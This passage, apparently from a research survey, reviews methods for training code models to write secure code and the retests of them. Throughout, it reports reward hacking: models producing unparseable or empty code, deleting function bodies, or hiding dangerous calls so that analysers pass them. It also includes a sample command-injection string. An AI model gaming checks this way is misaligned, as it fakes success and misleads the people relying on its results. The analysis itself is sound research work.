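Synthetic examples make it harder to separate data curation from targeted tuning. Secure-Instruct's secure-only version, for example, falls between the two. It uses the ordinary training loss, as tuning on cleaned data does, but each of its examples was generated to avoid a particular weakness.

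Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the two remedies differently in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*. They used CodeQL to find 37,540 vulnerable C files in CodeNet, a public collection of programs with descriptions of the problems they solve. They repaired the files automatically with hand-written rules. One rule adds a check that a request for memory has succeeded. The repairs removed 95 per cent of CodeQL's findings, and the researchers discarded the 3,565 files that still had problems.

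Chae and colleagues curated their data by replacing vulnerable files with repaired versions, and used only those repaired files for prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning. On 68 test prompts, StarCoder2-7B with prefix-tuning wrote 43 programs that compiled and had no CodeQL finding, up from 19 before tuning. Among programs that compiled, the secure share rose from 54 to 80 per cent. The largest model, CodeGen-16B, barely improved. It wrote 22 secure programs before tuning, 21 after prefix-tuning and 25 after prompt-tuning.

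Chae and colleagues did not tune a model on the unrepaired versions of the same files, so it is unknown how much the repairs contributed and how much the extra training on C did. ProSec also uses synthetic data but replaces supervised tuning with preference training.

### When one tool both labels and judges

Using one analyser for both training and testing is riskier with synthetic data, because the analyser's result may be the only evidence that a synthetic program is secure. With real fixes, a programmer has usually decided that the old code was dangerous, even if an analyser later confirms it.

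Generating many candidate repairs and keeping those that pass the analyser also selects for code that the analyser cannot assess. Suppose a model writes five repairs for a command injection flaw. Two remove the flaw, one leaves it visible, and two move the dangerous call into a library whose code the analyser cannot follow. The analyser accepts four repairs, but two of them are still vulnerable. A model trained on all four may learn to move dangerous calls to where the analyser cannot detect them.

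The results for the two models in Secure-Instruct that were weakest at coding are consistent with this problem. According to CodeQL, the secure-only version raised the security rate by 8 points for CodeGen2-7B and 12 for StarCoder-1B. On CWEval, which runs security tests instead, both tuned models scored slightly below their base versions. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, and a weak model may fail CWEval's tests because its code does not work, so analyser errors are only one possible explanation. CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B improved on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that their gains were not just an artefact of CodeQL.

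Requiring two analysers to agree, as Secure-Instruct does, reduces the risk but cannot catch flaws that both miss. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues ran Semgrep on the programs they had checked with CodeQL, the average overlap between the two sets of findings was 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement. They also had two outside reviewers inspect 96 programs, and the reviewers' initial agreement with the first author's judgements was 0.94 and 0.78.

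Li and colleagues read 291 programs that CodeQL had marked secure on CWEBench and agreed with every verdict. But Mou and colleagues found that CodeQL missed many flaws in their own scenarios. The scenarios may partly explain the difference, since at least 36 of CWEBench's 93 come from examples in CodeQL's own repository, and CodeQL's rules are likely to work best on those.

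## Preference and reinforcement training for secure code

Supervised tuning gives a model a program to imitate. Preference training gives it two programs for the same task and trains it to favour one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Preference training and reinforcement learning have both made models' code more secure, in some cases well beyond what supervised tuning achieved with the same data. But a model can satisfy a preference or earn a high score with safe code that doesn't work, so both methods need a way to prevent this.

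### A preference pair and a reward

Suppose the task is to list the files in a folder that a user names. A preference pair consists of this task and two answers, one preferred and one rejected:

```python
# Preferred
subprocess.run(["ls", "-la", "--", folder])

# Rejected
os.system("ls -la " + folder)
```

If a user types `docs; rm -rf ~`, the rejected version lists `docs` and then deletes the home directory. The preferred version treats the whole text as one folder name, so it deletes nothing.

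A common loss for such pairs is SimPO. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log P(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log P(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ sets how large a lead the preferred answer should have.

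With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss is 0.97 if both answers have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. It drops to 0.58 if the rejected answer's average falls to −1.0. But it also drops to 0.58 if the preferred answer's average falls to −1.0 and the rejected answer's falls to −1.5, even though the model becomes less likely to write the preferred answer. Supervised tuning doesn't have this problem, because its loss always rises when the example becomes less likely.

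A reward is a score for a program the model wrote, so it requires no example answer. A simple reward might be 1 if an analyser finds no command injection and 0 otherwise. The preferred program above would score 1, but so would `os.system("ls -la example/")`, which is safe only because it ignores the user's folder. Adding a unit test to the reward would catch this mistake.

### ProSec's pairs from a model's own mistakes

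Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROSEC* that commits are a poor source of security examples because programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit their code. This would help explain why SafeCoder's developers found so few fixes. Xu and colleagues also wanted a method for models that had already been through instruction tuning and later training, since returning to an earlier stage could lose the benefits of the later ones.

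ProSec therefore creates tasks that are likely to lead to insecure code. Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrites an ordinary programming task around a chosen weakness. In the paper's example, the original task is to write a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in some text. The new task is to write a web application that also displays the text, which creates an opportunity for cross-site scripting. The researchers generated 10,000 tasks for each weakness and kept the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about $5. These tasks led to about 25 times as many vulnerable programs as ordinary tasks did.

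The model to be tuned then answers the tasks. A static analyser flags vulnerable answers, and the same model repairs them using the analyser's findings. Each vulnerable answer is paired with a repair that passes the analyser. Xu and colleagues used repairs rather than answers that passed at the first attempt, because some of those answers avoid the weakness by not doing the task, as with the fixed `ls` command.

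Training on security repairs can also teach a model to apply them where they don't belong. A model that learns to neutralise text for a web page might do the same when it prints to a command line, where the change would corrupt the output. To counter this, ProSec includes preference pairs for ordinary tasks, in which the model's normal answer is preferred and the security repair is rejected. With 70 per cent of these pairs, 26 per cent of programs were vulnerable and the functional score was 45 per cent. With 10 per cent of the pairs, the vulnerable share fell to 6 per cent, but the functional score also fell, to 15 per cent.

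The main test used 694 tasks from CyberSecEval, and a multilingual version of HumanEval measured function.

| Model and preference data | Vulnerable programs | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, none | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder's | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec's | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, none | 52.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder's | 40.3% | 27.8% |
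| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec's | 26.0% | 29.0% |

Xu and colleagues describe the ProSec models as 25 and 35 per cent more secure than those trained on SafeCoder's data. These are relative reductions in the share of vulnerable programs, equivalent to 11 and 14 percentage points. Part of the advantage came from the size of ProSec's dataset, which is about seven times as large. On a sample of the tests, 33.1 per cent of programs were vulnerable with SafeCoder's data, 28.9 per cent with a same-sized subset of ProSec's and 25.0 per cent with all of ProSec's.

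The paper also concludes that security training works better after instruction tuning than during it. It compares ProSec's 26.0 per cent for CodeLlama with 42.9 per cent for a version instruction-tuned with SafeCoder, but the models learned from different data. Preference training on SafeCoder's data gave 40.3 per cent, so the data seems to have mattered much more than the stage.

### Localised preference optimisation

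SimPO compares whole programs, even though a secure program and its vulnerable counterpart may differ in only a few places. Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, limit the comparison to those places. Their method, localised preference optimisation (LPO), uses loss masks like those in SVEN and SafeCoder. The masked score of a program $y$ is

$$s(y,m)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_t m_t\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},R,x),$$

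where $m_t$ is the mask value of token $t$ and $R$ is a short explanation of the security risk, which the model learns to write before the code. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{LPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y^+,m^+)-s(y^-,m^-)-\gamma\bigr)-\alpha\sum_t(1-m^+_t)\log P(y^+_t\mid y^+_{<t},R,x).$$

The second term is a regulariser, which keeps the unmarked part of the secure program likely.

The DiSCo training set contains 9,987 Python examples covering 431 CWE entries. GPT-4o wrote the examples from 534 descriptions of security issues and a list of 75 libraries. Each example has a task, a vulnerable program, a repaired version and an explanation. The models first went through supervised tuning on the explanations and secure programs, then LPO.

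The table gives the share of insecure programs on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks, and pass@1 on HumanEval-X. A program counts as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit finds any security issue, whether or not the task targets it.

| Model | Insecure, base | Insecure, supervised | Insecure, SimPO | Insecure, LPO | pass@1, base | pass@1, supervised | pass@1, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
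| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Supervised tuning nearly halved the share of insecure code, and SimPO on the same data reduced it almost no further. LPO roughly halved the share again for three of the models, and it was the most secure method in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security benchmark. Most models lost little functional correctness with LPO, but Mistral-7B scored more than 8 points lower on pass@1 than it did with supervised tuning. On MBXP, a second programming benchmark, all four models did slightly worse with LPO than with supervised tuning.

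The regulariser is LPO's main protection against useless code. Without it, StarCoder2's share of insecure code fell further, to 8.0 per cent, but its pass@1 dropped from 38.9 to 27.4 per cent. Saqib and colleagues report that models trained without it exploited the analysers by producing incoherent or unparseable code. Removing the explanations reduced pass@1 even more, to 18.8 per cent. The security tasks had no unit tests.

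The masks also cover changes that are not security fixes. In one training example, the vulnerable program makes a web request with an obsolete encryption protocol and no certificate check. The repaired version corrects both problems but adds error handling and a printed message, and the mask covers these additions too. This may explain the unnecessary error handling that Saqib and colleagues found in the output of some tuned models.

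Unlike SafeCoder, LPO was effective on weaknesses missing from its training data. When the researchers removed all training examples of the CWE entries in two benchmarks, 16.6 per cent of StarCoder2's code on SecurityEval was insecure, compared with 11.4 per cent with the full data and 56.3 per cent for the base model. DiSCo covers so many entries that the remaining examples probably included weaknesses closely related to the removed ones, so this doesn't show that the model would avoid an entirely unfamiliar kind of flaw.

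Wang, Das and colleagues later used the same loss to train two small sets of added weights, one to prefer secure code and the other to prefer vulnerable code.

### SecCoderX's learned judge

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced SecCoderX, which scores new programs throughout training, whereas ProSec and LPO use a fixed set of pairs. The model writes ten programs for each task, and the GRPO algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The 24,000 tasks cover 24 CWE entries and five languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro created them by making up software projects in which known vulnerable code might appear.

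A second language model, based on Qwen3-8B, judges whether each program contains the weakness that its task makes likely. Wu and colleagues trained this judge on 37,000 examples with explanations from GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. They preferred a learned judge to static analysers because analysers can be slow, cover a limited range of weaknesses and often require code that compiles.

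Unit tests for so many tasks would have been expensive, so SecCoderX compares each program with the answer that the model gave before training. The full reward is

$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}(1+r_{\text{ast}}).$$

- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code has the required formatting and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds no target weakness and 0 otherwise.
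- $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30 per cent shorter or 50 per cent longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 per cent shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures how closely the program's structure matches the original, from 0 to 1, ignoring names.

A correctly formatted, secure program of similar length with a structural match of 0.8 scores 7.6. An insecure program of similar length scores 2, and an empty but correctly formatted program scores −3 even though the judge finds no weakness in it. The formula therefore discourages a model from deleting most of its code. But a secure program that returns the wrong variable can still score nearly the maximum of 8, far more than an insecure program that works.

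Wu and colleagues tested three models with the Effective Safety Rate. This metric multiplies each program's functional score by 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it is not, then averages the results. On CWEval, the functional score is the share of unit tests passed. On CyberSecEval, which has no unit tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the programs.

| Model | Version | HumanEval+ pass@1 | CWEval, functional score | CWEval, Effective Safety Rate | Average Effective Safety Rate |
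|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Base | 26.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| | ProSec | 26.0% | 27.4% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| | SecCoderX | 28.3% | 44.9% | 18.1% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Base | 75.0% | 59.1% | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| | ProSec | 68.8% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| | SecCoderX | 77.7% | 56.5% | 34.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Base | 79.9% | 60.2% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| | ProSec | 59.5% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
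| | SecCoderX | 82.7% | 56.1% | 34.3% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline gain of about 10 per cent is relative and amounts to 2 to 3.5 percentage points. On CWEval, where tests measured function directly, the rate rose for both Qwen models but fell slightly for CodeLlama. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 1.4 points there, equivalent to fewer than two of the benchmark's 119 tasks. An untuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters averaged 41.8 per cent, so using a larger model helped more than SecCoderX's training.

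ProSec did much worse in these tests than in its own evaluation. CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+ was the same before and after ProSec, but its functional score on CWEval's security tasks fell from 42.5 to 27.4 per cent. An ordinary programming benchmark can therefore miss damage that appears on security tasks. The review *SoK* (2026) recommends joint scores for function and security. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen result needs some caution because Wu and colleagues had to train that ProSec model themselves with data made for CodeLlama.

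### SRCode's token-level rewards

A single reward for a whole program doesn't identify which part made it secure. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, address this with SRCode, in which a much larger model acts as a teacher and selects the tokens that implement a protection. The reward for token $t_j$ in a program of $L$ tokens is

$$r_j=r_{\text{orig},j}+r^+_j+r^-_j,$$

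where $r_{\text{orig},j}$ comes from a separate reward model. The bonus $r^+_j$ is a constant $\alpha$ for tokens in the teacher's selection and 0 for others. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, $r^-_j$ is $r_{\text{global}}/L$, an equal share of a penalty for the whole program. The penalty covers every token because many vulnerabilities come from a missing check, so there is no single token to blame.

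Quan and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and the upper limit of the penalty to 0.2. If that limit applies to $r_{\text{global}}$, a vulnerable program with five selected tokens gets bonuses totalling 1.0 and a penalty of at most 0.2. Together, these terms would give it a higher reward than a program with no protection and no vulnerability. The published reward has no term for unit tests, so preventing broken code depends on the separate reward model and the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

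The data came from 3,289 samples in PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the code, and the researchers checked the repairs with CodeQL and read some of them themselves. This produced 2,500 tasks covering 14 types of weakness. The researchers used supervised tuning to train models to detect and repair vulnerabilities, then reinforcement learning to train them to write secure code.

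The researchers removed parts of the method to measure the effect of each on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The CWEval column gives secure-pass@1 for C and C++. The other two columns give the share of programs or tasks without a detected vulnerability.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Supervised only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Supervised, then ordinary rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
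| Token-level rewards only | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Supervised, then token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards produced lower scores on all three benchmarks than supervised tuning alone. Token-level rewards reversed this and raised secure-pass@1 by about 6 points over supervised tuning. The CWEval scores differ by multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests the benchmark had only about 52 tasks. If so, the gain over supervised tuning came from just three tasks.

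In one example, models had to write a function that reads an array position from text and returns −1 for invalid input. The SRCode model's function did this, but the one from the model trained with ordinary rewards closed the whole program. This avoids reading outside the array, but it fails to return the required value and lets an attacker shut down the software.

SRCode also raised secure-pass@1 from 21.2 to 23.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 25.0 to 32.7 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. None of the three models did worse on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval. Quan and colleagues found that models trained on DiSCo scored below their base models on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, but DiSCo contains only Python, so this was not a fair test of LPO.

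### Gains over supervised tuning

LPO provides the best evidence that a preference objective can add to the gains from supervised tuning, because LPO and supervised tuning used the same data. Across the four models, supervised tuning reduced the average share of insecure code on SecurityEval from 56 to 30 per cent, and LPO reduced it to 16 per cent. Supervised tuning produced nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. The evidence for code that both works and is secure is limited to SRCode's small gain on CWEval.

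Neither ProSec nor SecCoderX reports results for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own secure programs. ProSec's advantage over SafeCoder's data therefore doesn't show that preference training works better than supervised fine-tuning. SecCoderX differs from SafeCoder in its data, the starting model's training and the objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective either.

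Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a better model either. Other researchers had trained PurpCode-14B with reinforcement learning, but in Wu and colleagues' tests its average Effective Safety Rate was 32.0 per cent, well below that of the untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wang, Mündler and colleagues found that reasoning models tuned with SecPI wrote secure, working code substantially more often than PurpCode. However, PurpCode started from a model without that kind of reasoning, so the difference may not be due only to the training method.

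### Dependence on the judge and the data

A reward is useful only if it can distinguish good programs from bad ones. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that weights function at 0.6 and security, as measured by Bandit, at 0.4. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all had the same security score. Identical scores give a model no information about which of its programs are safer.

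SecCoderX's judge has the opposite problem and gives too many false warnings. Across four benchmarks, it caught 81 per cent of vulnerable programs, but only 59 per cent of its warnings were correct. On a set in which half the programs are vulnerable, these figures imply that it also flags about 56 per cent of the secure ones. Many secure programs would go unrewarded during training, and the model might learn to write whatever avoids a warning.

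A correct verdict can rest on bad reasoning. In the paper's example of a successful judgement, the judge correctly labels a C++ function as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. Its explanation is that the function writes to memory before checking the position, but the printed code checks first. Wu and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its verdict, so the training did nothing to correct such explanations.

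The judge still provided a useful signal. Without the vulnerability reward, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average Effective Safety Rate fell from 35.8 to 33.2 per cent, close to the base model's 32.5 per cent. Removing the structural comparison lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but raised the security score by 2, and the combined rate hardly changed.

ProSec's measured effect on security depends on the test used. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ProSec raised the share of secure programs on CyberSecEval by 8 to 13 percentage points for the three models. On CWEval, which runs the programs to test their security, the share fell by 6 to 18 points. ProSec had filtered its training pairs with the kind of static analyser that CyberSecEval uses for scoring, so its models may have learned to pass that analyser's checks. Broken programs can also fail CWEval's security tests, so part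 of the drop may reflect code that doesn't work.

The quality of the training pairs matters too, although a few errors seem to do little harm. CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4 per cent of the supposedly secure programs that GPT-4o wrote for DiSCo. After GPT-4o revised the code once using the analysers' warnings, 12.7 per cent still had problems. StarCoder2 produced insecure code 30.7 per cent of the time when tuned on the unrevised data and 11.4 per cent when tuned on the revised data. Removing the remaining flawed examples made almost no difference. Two further rounds of revision lowered the error rate in the data to 9.4 per cent but made the programs overcomplicated, and the model tuned on them did slightly worse on both security and function. The same analysers guided the revisions and scored the model, so part of the large gain from the first revision may reflect their particular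 rules.

SRCode gets much of its supervision from other models. DeepSeek-R1 repairs the training code, and the 480-billion-parameter teacher selects which tokens to reward and classifies programs as vulnerable or not. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge of security limits the quality of the training. If the teacher misclassifies an ineffective check as a real protection, the token-level reward will reinforce that check.

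Running attacks against the generated code tests its security more directly. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes six training runs that all reward passing unit tests and differ only in their security reward. In one run, prepared attacks replace the static analyser, and a program loses its security reward only if an attack succeeds. The evaluation uses 164 held-out tasks and separate tests not used in training. However, the attacking model writes its attacks only once, from the base model's answers, so they could miss new kinds of flaw that the model being trained develops later.

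## Retesting SVEN and SafeCoder for code that is both secure and working

SVEN and SafeCoder both reached security rates of about 90 per cent in their developers' tests, but those tests checked whether code worked on a separate set of problems, so they could not show how many of the secure programs worked. Other researchers have since tested the same programs for both security and function. In these retests, SVEN kept only a small part of its gain, and SafeCoder usually lowered the share of programs that were both secure and working. Some of the retests are strict in ways that could hide a real benefit.

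### SVEN on the CodeGuard+ benchmark

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark called CodeGuard+ to measure secure-pass@k, a metric they defined. It has 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 CWE entries. They adapted 31 prompts from the Copilot scenarios and 60 from SecurityEval, and wrote unit tests for all of them. Many prompts first needed a clearer task. One scenario asked for code to "unsubscribe" an email address without explaining what that meant. The new version asks for code that deletes the address from a local database file, which a test can inspect. A program counted as secure only if neither CodeQL nor Sonar's analyser found a vulnerability.

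The researchers tested CodeGen-2.7B with and without the prefix that SVEN's developers had released, using the same sampling method as the original study.

| Measure | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 |
| pass@1 | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 |
| secure-pass@1 | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 |

SVEN's security rate is 71.91 per cent, but it scores only 29.14 per cent on secure-pass@1, which also requires the programs to work. CodeGen's score also falls, by about half, so SVEN's gains over CodeGen are more informative than the drop. SVEN improved the security rate by 18 points but secure-pass@1 by only 3.

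The prefix did make working code more secure. Dividing secure-pass@1 by pass@1 shows that about 52 per cent of CodeGen's working programs were secure, compared with 68 per cent of SVEN's. But SVEN produced fewer working programs, which cancelled out most of that improvement.

Changing the sampling method helped more than SVEN did. With beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once instead of one, CodeGen reached a secure-pass@1 of 33.77 per cent without any security training, compared with 29.14 per cent for SVEN with the original sampling method. Adding SVEN to beam sampling raised the score by another 2.5 percentage points.

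Some tasks also had large losses that the average doesn't show. CodeGuard+ has 33 prompts on the nine weaknesses in SVEN's training data. On 11 of these prompts, SVEN's security rate was at least as high as CodeGen's, but its secure-pass@1 was lower. One of the 11 tasks is to greet a user by name on a web page. All of SVEN's valid programs for this task were secure, compared with 23 per cent of CodeGen's. But only 4 per cent of SVEN's programs were both secure and working, compared with 18 per cent of CodeGen's.

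The largest loss, 74 points, was on the email task. In one failed program, SVEN sent the database the query `SELECT?` and supplied the email address separately. The query has the placeholder of a parameterised query, but it names no table and deletes nothing. In another task, which was to check whether a web address responded, SVEN wrote only comments. Both programs count as secure because they contain nothing to attack.

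Under beam sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 51 per cent on the weaknesses it was trained on and 28 per cent on the other 25. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that SVEN does not generalise. However, they do not give CodeGen's scores for the two groups under the same sampling method, so the second group may simply contain harder tasks.

### Two thousand Python tasks

Dai and colleagues ran a larger test of SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that involve no training. One is Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, which forces or blocks certain phrases as the model writes. The other, PromSec, repeatedly rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no vulnerability in the resulting code.

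The tasks came from two Python datasets. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, with an average of 5.6 unit tests each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 tasks, each labelled with the weakness it might provoke, but it came without the unit tests that Dai and colleagues needed. They therefore had a language model write inputs for each task, ran the dataset's reference solution on them, and used the outputs as the correct answers. The resulting dataset, which they call SecCodePLT+, has an average of 7.5 tests per task.

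The retest covered SVEN and SafeCoder on five open models and used the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer to check every program. For the joint scores, a program counted as secure only if none of the three reported a vulnerability.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), a revised version of the study, adds statistical comparisons with each base model. The joint scores for SVEN and SafeCoder appear only in charts, so the table gives the change in secure-pass@1 as Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to the spread of the data. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

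| Base model | SVEN, BigCodeBench | SafeCoder, BigCodeBench | SVEN, SecCodePLT+ | SafeCoder, SecCodePLT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.24* | 0.18* | 0.02 | 0.12* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.10* | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.18* | 0.12* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.08* | 0.21* | 0.11* | 0.03 |
| StarCoder-1B | 0.08 | 0.10* | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues report these values without a plus or minus sign, but they describe the changes on BigCodeBench as reductions. Eight of the ten BigCodeBench comparisons are significant. SafeCoder made no clear difference to Qwen2.5-Coder, which contradicts the study's broader claim that every method except constrained decoding significantly lowered the joint scores.

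On SecCodePLT+, only two of the ten differences are significant, and Dai and colleagues report that almost no method improved the joint score. The tasks may be too hard to show a difference, since GPT-4o passed all the unit tests on 8.7 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent on BigCodeBench. The low score could also mean that some tests check for details missing from the task descriptions.

The two other methods had mixed results. Constrained decoding improved the joint score on BigCodeBench for CodeLlama and Mistral, but the researchers had based its constraints on weaknesses that analysers found in the base model's answers. PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's secure-pass@1 on BigCodeBench from 32 to 24 per cent and did not significantly change GPT-4o's.

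### Working programs that stopped working

Dai and colleagues also compared the base and tuned models task by task. The next table covers only tasks where the base model's program was secure and working, and gives the share where the tuned model's program was secure but did not work.

| Base model | SVEN, BigCodeBench | SafeCoder, BigCodeBench | SVEN, SecCodePLT+ | SafeCoder, SecCodePLT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
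| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% | 77% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% | 24% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% | 37% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% | 67% | 27% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% | 21% | 21% |

These losses brought no security benefit, because the analysers had found no security flaws in the original programs. On BigCodeBench, the percentages for DeepSeek-Coder imply that SVEN broke 132 of 222 programs that were already secure and working. It also replaced 69 of 146 insecure but working programs with secure ones that failed.

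The table probably exaggerates the net loss, since it leaves out tasks that only the tuned model solved. Two equally good versions of a model will also solve somewhat different tasks. A control group tuned on ordinary code would have shown how much difference to expect.

Tuning also sometimes introduced vulnerabilities. On BigCodeBench, at most about 1 per cent of secure, working programs became insecure but still worked. On SecCodePLT+, the figure for Mistral was 9 per cent with SVEN and 6 per cent with SafeCoder.

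### Removed code and irrelevant output

Dai and colleagues read the DeepSeek-Coder cases from BigCodeBench in which a working but insecure program was replaced by an apparently secure one that failed, and sorted them into five categories to find out how this had happened. The counts here are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Cases | Removed code | Junk output | Unrelated to the task | Missed vulnerability | Other |
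|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removed code was the most common problem for every method. In the study's example, the task was to create a number of text files in a given folder, write a random digit in each and return to the start of each file. DeepSeek-Coder's original function passed all the tests, but Dai and colleagues judged it vulnerable to path traversal (CWE-22) because it used the folder name without checking it. With constrained decoding, the model kept the imports and the function's declaration but left out its body. This removed the vulnerability only because the function no longer created any files.

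Removed code also accounted for three quarters of SVEN's cases and 12 of SafeCoder's 20, although neither method produced that example. Both methods train a model to be less likely to generate certain code, and the model can do this by leaving out a risky operation. SafeCoder's training data includes secure replacements, but a model may not have learned the right one for a task unlike those examples.

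Irrelevant output was less common. Six of SVEN's 69 cases were junk, such as the word "task" repeated, and none of SafeCoder's were. Neither method produced sensible code for the wrong task. Five of SafeCoder's broken programs still had a vulnerability that the analysers had missed.

The examination covered only one model and one dataset, and SafeCoder's percentages are based on 20 programs. The results show that these failures occur, but their frequency could be quite different in other models.

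### How many flaws CodeQL missed

CodeQL rated nearly every program in Dai and colleagues' test as secure, including those from the untuned models. Bearer and Bandit gave security scores about 25 points lower for most models. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, the scores were 99 per cent from CodeQL, 75 per cent from Bandit and 65 per cent from Bearer.

To see which tool was right, the researchers judged a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B with SVEN had written for SecCodePLT+. They report sampling 44 programs, but each row of their results adds up to 42, 21 vulnerable and 21 secure.

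| Tool | Vulnerable programs caught | Secure programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a language model | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs, or about 90 per cent, which is much worse than the "more than 20 per cent" given in the paper's introduction. The two language models flagged almost everything, so Dai and colleagues left them out of the joint scores.

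Combining the three analysers helped only partly. Together they caught 9 to 14 of the vulnerable programs, depending on how much their findings overlapped, so they missed at least a third. They also wrongly flagged 6 to 8 of the 21 secure programs.

These figures depend on the researchers' own definition of a vulnerability, which is sometimes debatable. In another of their examples, the task is to run a backup script that the user supplies and log the result. Dai and colleagues count running the script as command injection that CodeQL overlooked. But the task requires running the script, and whether that is dangerous depends on who is allowed to choose it. If the hand-checked sample includes similar cases, CodeQL's true miss rate is lower than 90 per cent.

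### SafeCoder on newer models

When they introduced SRCode, Quan and colleagues also tested SafeCoder on three newer models. For each model, they measured secure-pass@1 on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, and security alone on CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval.

| Model | CWEval, base | CWEval, SafeCoder | CodeLMSec, base | CodeLMSec, SafeCoder | CyberSecEval, base | CyberSecEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
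| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 21.2% | 13.5% | 73.4% | 76.7% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9% | 19.2% | 75.9% | 87.2% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0% | 23.1% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 72.3% |

SafeCoder improved all six security-only scores but lowered all three joint scores, which count code that is both secure and working. The joint scores are based on only about 52 tasks, so even the largest drop, from 28.9 to 19.2 per cent, is a difference of about five tasks.

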